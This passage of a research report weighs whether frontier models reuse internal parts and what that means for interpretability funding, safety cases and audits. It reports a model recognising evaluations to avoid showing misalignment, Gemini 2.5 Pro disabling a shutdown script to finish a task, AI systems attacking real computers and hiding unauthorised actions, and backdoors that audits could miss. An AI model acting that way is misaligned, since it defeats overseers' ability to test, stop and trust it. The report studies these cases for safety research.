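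Another worry is that a safety case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that companies work under time pressure and that AI tools can now write coherent documents without any person understanding them. They propose two additions to a safety case:

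- An Understanding Basis explains how the argument fits together, what ties it to facts, which simplifications it uses, and how well it agrees with outside sources.
- A Personal Understanding Statement presents evidence that the person making the decision can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. It also lists what that person doesn't understand, and whether this matters.

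Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to use an AI coding agent. The exercise led them to change the safety argument and the system's design. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so it isn't clear how well the tests work.

Their question of whether a simplification is true enough for the decision at hand is especially relevant to interpretability. Wang and colleagues' circuit may be accurate enough to explain how GPT-2 small usually chooses the right name, but not to support the claim that nothing else in the model can affect the choice.

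### What an audit could claim in each case

The more a model reuses its parts, the further an auditor can generalise from the flaws researchers have studied. Suppose the chance of a flaw before the audit is again 10%, and the audit detects 90% of flaws that work through familiar shared parts but only 10% of flaws with their own mechanisms. A clean audit then reduces the chance of a flaw to 1.5% if 95% of possible flaws would use shared parts, to 5.3% if half would, and to 8.7% if only 5% would.

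The clean result looks the same in all three cases, so an auditor who wrongly assumed that the model mostly reused its parts could report a risk of 1.5% when 8.7% was justified. A safety case that relies on reuse therefore needs evidence that the model reuses its parts in the kinds of behaviour that could be dangerous, not only in arithmetic or copying names.

The table compares what an auditor could claim in each case. Safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole even when most parts are reusable.

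| Claim | Mostly reusable parts | A mixture | Mostly task-specific mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This flaw is present" | Yes, and the parts involved suggest where else to look | Yes, but the finding may not extend to other tasks | Yes, for the task examined |
| "This suspected flaw is absent" | Often, if the auditor has checked the parts the flaw would need and ruled out backups | Only for flaws that researchers have shown to depend on shared parts | Only for the tasks and inputs examined |
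| "No serious flaw is present" | Only if the auditor can also account for how the parts interact | No, though an auditor could estimate the remaining risk if they knew what share of flaws would use shared parts | No, except on a set of inputs limited enough to check completely |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean audit, in the example above | 1.5% | 5.3% | 8.7% |

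## How to divide research effort under uncertainty

Nobody knows whether frontier models mostly reuse their parts, but companies and funders have to decide now which research to pay for. They have four broad options, which rely on compositionality to different degrees:

- Full reverse-engineering tries to identify all of a model's parts and explain how they interact. It needs mechanism reuse to keep the list of parts manageable, and near-decomposability so that the parts explain the whole.
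- Targeted tools, such as probes, address one problem at a time. They need only some internal pattern that recurs across cases of that problem.
- Training models that are easier to decompose doesn't require ordinary models to reuse their parts. It does require that a model forced to have a simple structure can still do useful work at an acceptable cost.
- Work that does not look inside includes behavioural tests, reading chains of thought and restricting what a model has access to. It assumes nothing about a model's internals, but the tests have to resemble the situations that matter.

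### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any activation readable. In March 2025 it published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* and reduced its work on them.

The main test was detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. The team compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that used only the entries of a sparse autoencoder. A probe that used a single entry could not fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected it to do better, because a classifier built from a few readable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the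 gap.

An ordinary probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it read the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded relevant information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) had warned that the loss from a single autoencoder was usually equivalent to throwing away more than 90%, or even 99%, of a model's training compute, and that tracing circuits requires several autoencoders.

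These results are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against the idea that models have reusable parts. The ordinary probe worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so some trace of harmful intent recurred across prompts. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has any information about a person.

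### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, explaining why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its researchers now start from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They then choose a task on which they can measure progress with current models, and try the simplest methods first.

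Google DeepMind's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found this direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but considers it an important possibility to check.

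In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team told it that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied.

The team thinks full reverse-engineering is still far off because dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, backup mechanisms make interventions hard to interpret, and models that use tools over many steps are harder to explain. It also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five, in case AGI arrives that soon. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda goes further and thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

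The more moderate written position is that reverse-engineering is one bet among several, and that an *additional* researcher would probably do more good on pragmatic work. That depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which is unclear. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that pragmatic interpretability has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. DeepMind's team says it is hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

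### Anthropic's change of priorities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for investing heavily in interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hoped researchers would eventually be able to examine a model much as doctors use an MRI scan, and find tendencies to lie or seek power as well as weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He expected this to take five to ten years but thought extremely capable AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

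A deadline like this is a reason to spend more on interpretability, but also to prefer methods that work soon. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the previous year. The team used to concentrate on decomposing models into components and describing how these interact, aiming to understand models fully. It now focuses more on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at other levels of detail.

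Anthropic's team works on catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that models now do more reasoning without writing it down. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

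These reasons concern what safety work needs now, so the change is only weak evidence about whether models have reusable parts. It is still some evidence, because Anthropic's team has unusually good access to frontier models and had pursued full decomposition for years. The team would have been less likely to move away from it if they had been close to success.

### Goodfire's bet on neurons and agents

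Goodfire is betting that detailed understanding is closer than most researchers think. Cammarata wants researchers to stop building second networks to untangle a model and to study the model's own neurons and circuits instead, with experiments "at agentic scale", in which AI agents do much of the testing. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

Later investigations could reuse one set of neuron descriptions, although so far there is better evidence that the descriptions are readable than that they explain the model's computations. Jacob Hilton also objected that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

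OpenAI nevertheless named Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), as one of four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The others are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire while its staff were investigating how its models had caused security breaches in the summer. Chief executive Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

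This shows demand for explanations of what models do, but not that Goodfire's methods can supply them. A company that OpenAI has considered buying may also find it harder to judge OpenAI's models independently. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### The case against mechanistic work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources (*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule, because the atmosphere's behaviour arises from countless interactions that make sense only at a larger scale. In this report's terms, they doubt that models are nearly decomposable.

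They also point out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can keep in mind might fit in a kilobyte. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. A summary has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good argument against expecting to explain a frontier model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against a long catalogue that AI agents search for an auditor. A large system can also have a much shorter description than its size suggests. For example, the machine with 10,000 stored sums gives the same answers as the one with 200 entries, and training might produce the larger machine even though the smaller one is possible.

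Their other argument is the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, these components performed worse. AI agents have since greatly reduced the effort such work takes, but a circuit may still not extend to a new format.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, the study of patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to jailbreak. It depends much less on compositionality than a catalogue does, but it still involves reading and changing a model's internals. So Hendrycks and Hiscott are arguing more for targeted tools than for ignoring those internals.

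### The case for continuing

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information that is easy to misread. A debugger shows the program's whole state, which often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong from the start. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most with questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming.

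Gao's other reason is that future AI may differ greatly from today's. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. For example, suppose auditors subtract the same kind of direction in a later model as in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour stays at 0%. Either the model is aligned, or it represents being tested in some other way and still recognises the test. The auditors would need to understand more about the model to tell which.

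A reader of DeepMind's post objected to the researchers' insistence on a plan for having an impact. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had considered only projects likely to have an impact within ten years. DeepMind's researchers concede that the biggest discoveries may come from curiosity alone, and disagree among themselves about how much to prioritise it. They reply that many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it.

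### Building compositional structure in

Developers could also try to give models a simpler structure instead of hoping to find one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron has a connection to every channel of the residual stream. They trained models in which most of these connections don't exist, as follows:

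1. Update the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping fewer weights as training goes on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

Spreading one concept over many neurons takes many connections, so limiting a model's connections favours keeping each concept in one place.

For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, the researchers searched their models for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced everything outside it with average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

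One task was to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it, and a person can check every step of the circuit that does this. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary training run cost $100 million, a comparable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. For a fixed number of non-zero weights, making the model larger improved its ability and interpretability. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. DeepMind's team saw no sign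 that such methods would become cheap enough for frontier models, and the 2026 work on individual parameters in weight-sparse transformers still used small models.

A model could also have a small but separate circuit for every task, which would still leave an auditor with a very long list. Even if each circuit took one-sixteenth of the effort to explain, the unexplained share of behaviour would fall by only a little more than half with the long tail described earlier (α = 0.3). Researchers would have to show that the same parts do the same jobs in different tasks before sparse training could support a short catalogue.

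Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model at each layer. Changing a concept in the sparse model could then produce a corresponding change in the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, but if the method worked on large models, a company could deploy the ordinary model and study the sparse one. An auditor would still need to know what the bridges fail to translate, because that could include a backdoor.

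### A decision table

A funder can compare the four options by estimating what each would be worth both if models mostly reuse their parts and if they mostly don't. The payoffs in this table are illustrative and in arbitrary units. The last three columns give the average payoff for different probabilities that parts are mostly reusable.

| Use of effort | Mostly reusable parts | Mostly task-specific mechanisms | Average at 20% | Average at 50% | Average at 80% |
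|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse-engineering | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Targeted tools | 6 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Training models that are easier to decompose | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Work that does not look inside | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Full reverse-engineering has the highest value if a model's parts are reusable and the lowest if they aren't. Targeted tools depend less on reuse, though it makes a detector more likely to work on unfamiliar cases. Sparse training is more useful when ordinary models lack reusable parts, but its current cost keeps its value low in both cases.

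Both targeted tools and work that does not examine model internals score at least 4, whether or not model behaviour is compositional. A funder has reason to support both even if one scores higher, because they can catch different flaws.

With p as the probability that parts are mostly reusable, full reverse-engineering beats targeted tools when

10p + 1(1 − p) > 6p + 4(1 − p)

which means when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. But this assumes that researchers are certain to succeed if the parts are reusable. They would also have to identify the right units, account for how the parts interact and finish in time to be useful. Let s be their chance of doing all this, and suppose the payoff is 1 if they fail. The condition becomes

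p > 3 / (9s − 2)

The threshold rises to 63% at s = 75% and to 88% at s = 60%. If s is below about 56%, full reverse-engineering is never the better choice in this example, even if every part is reusable.

The result also depends on how valuable success would be. If a full account of a model were worth 100 instead of 10, reverse-engineering would be the better choice at any p above 38%, even with a 10% chance of success. Gao and Nanda could therefore agree on how compositional models are and still choose differently, because they disagree about the chance of success or the value of full understanding.

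Cheaper sparse training would also change the ranking. If its payoff with task-specific mechanisms rose from 3 to 6, it would be the best of the four options whenever p was below one third. A developer who thinks ordinary models are badly fractured therefore has the strongest reason to work on reducing its cost.

Funders can divide their effort between reverse-engineering and targeted tools. Suppose each programme has diminishing returns, so that its benefit grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. At p = 20%, reverse-engineering should then get about 29% of the effort if success is certain whenever parts are reusable, and about 16% if s is one half. But full reverse-engineering might have increasing returns, because a half-finished catalogue of a model's mechanisms can't show that the model lacks a dangerous one. In that case, spreading effort thinly could waste much of it.

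Research on p itself could be a good investment. At p = 40%, targeted tools are the best option in the table, with an average payoff of 4.8. A funder who could learn the answer before choosing would get 10 in 40% of cases and 4 in the rest, an average of 6.4.

### Whether compositionality should decide the matter

DeepMind's researchers think the choice doesn't depend on whether models are fully compositional. They believe networks have some readable structure that explains the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. They are willing to work with the readable structure and leave the rest unexplained. They say their change of direction doesn't depend on this picture of networks, because partial understanding has already produced useful results.

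In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the pseudonymous blogger yogesh objects that researchers can't pursue understanding and measurable results side by side, because measurement crowds out understanding. Yogesh cites natural language autoencoders as a method that provides neither, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts that an auditor wants to monitor. That verdict is too harsh, because these descriptions led Anthropic's researchers to the flawed training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in Russian. But DeepMind's researchers also see the danger in pursuing measurable results, and warn that a team that optimises too hard for one task may only learn to exploit its quirks.

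Compositionality matters little when a team already has a suspicious behaviour to investigate. The team can look for the cause and test its explanation by changing the prompt, the activations or the training data. Explaining that one incident may be enough, even if the explanation doesn't extend to other tasks.

A company that wants to claim that no serious flaw remains can't set aside the tail of messy rules so easily, because a backdoor could be one of them. DeepMind's researchers suggest that it may be enough to "ignore/bound" these rules, but only a bound would support the company's claim. Gross and colleagues struggled to prove tight bounds even for single-layer transformers.
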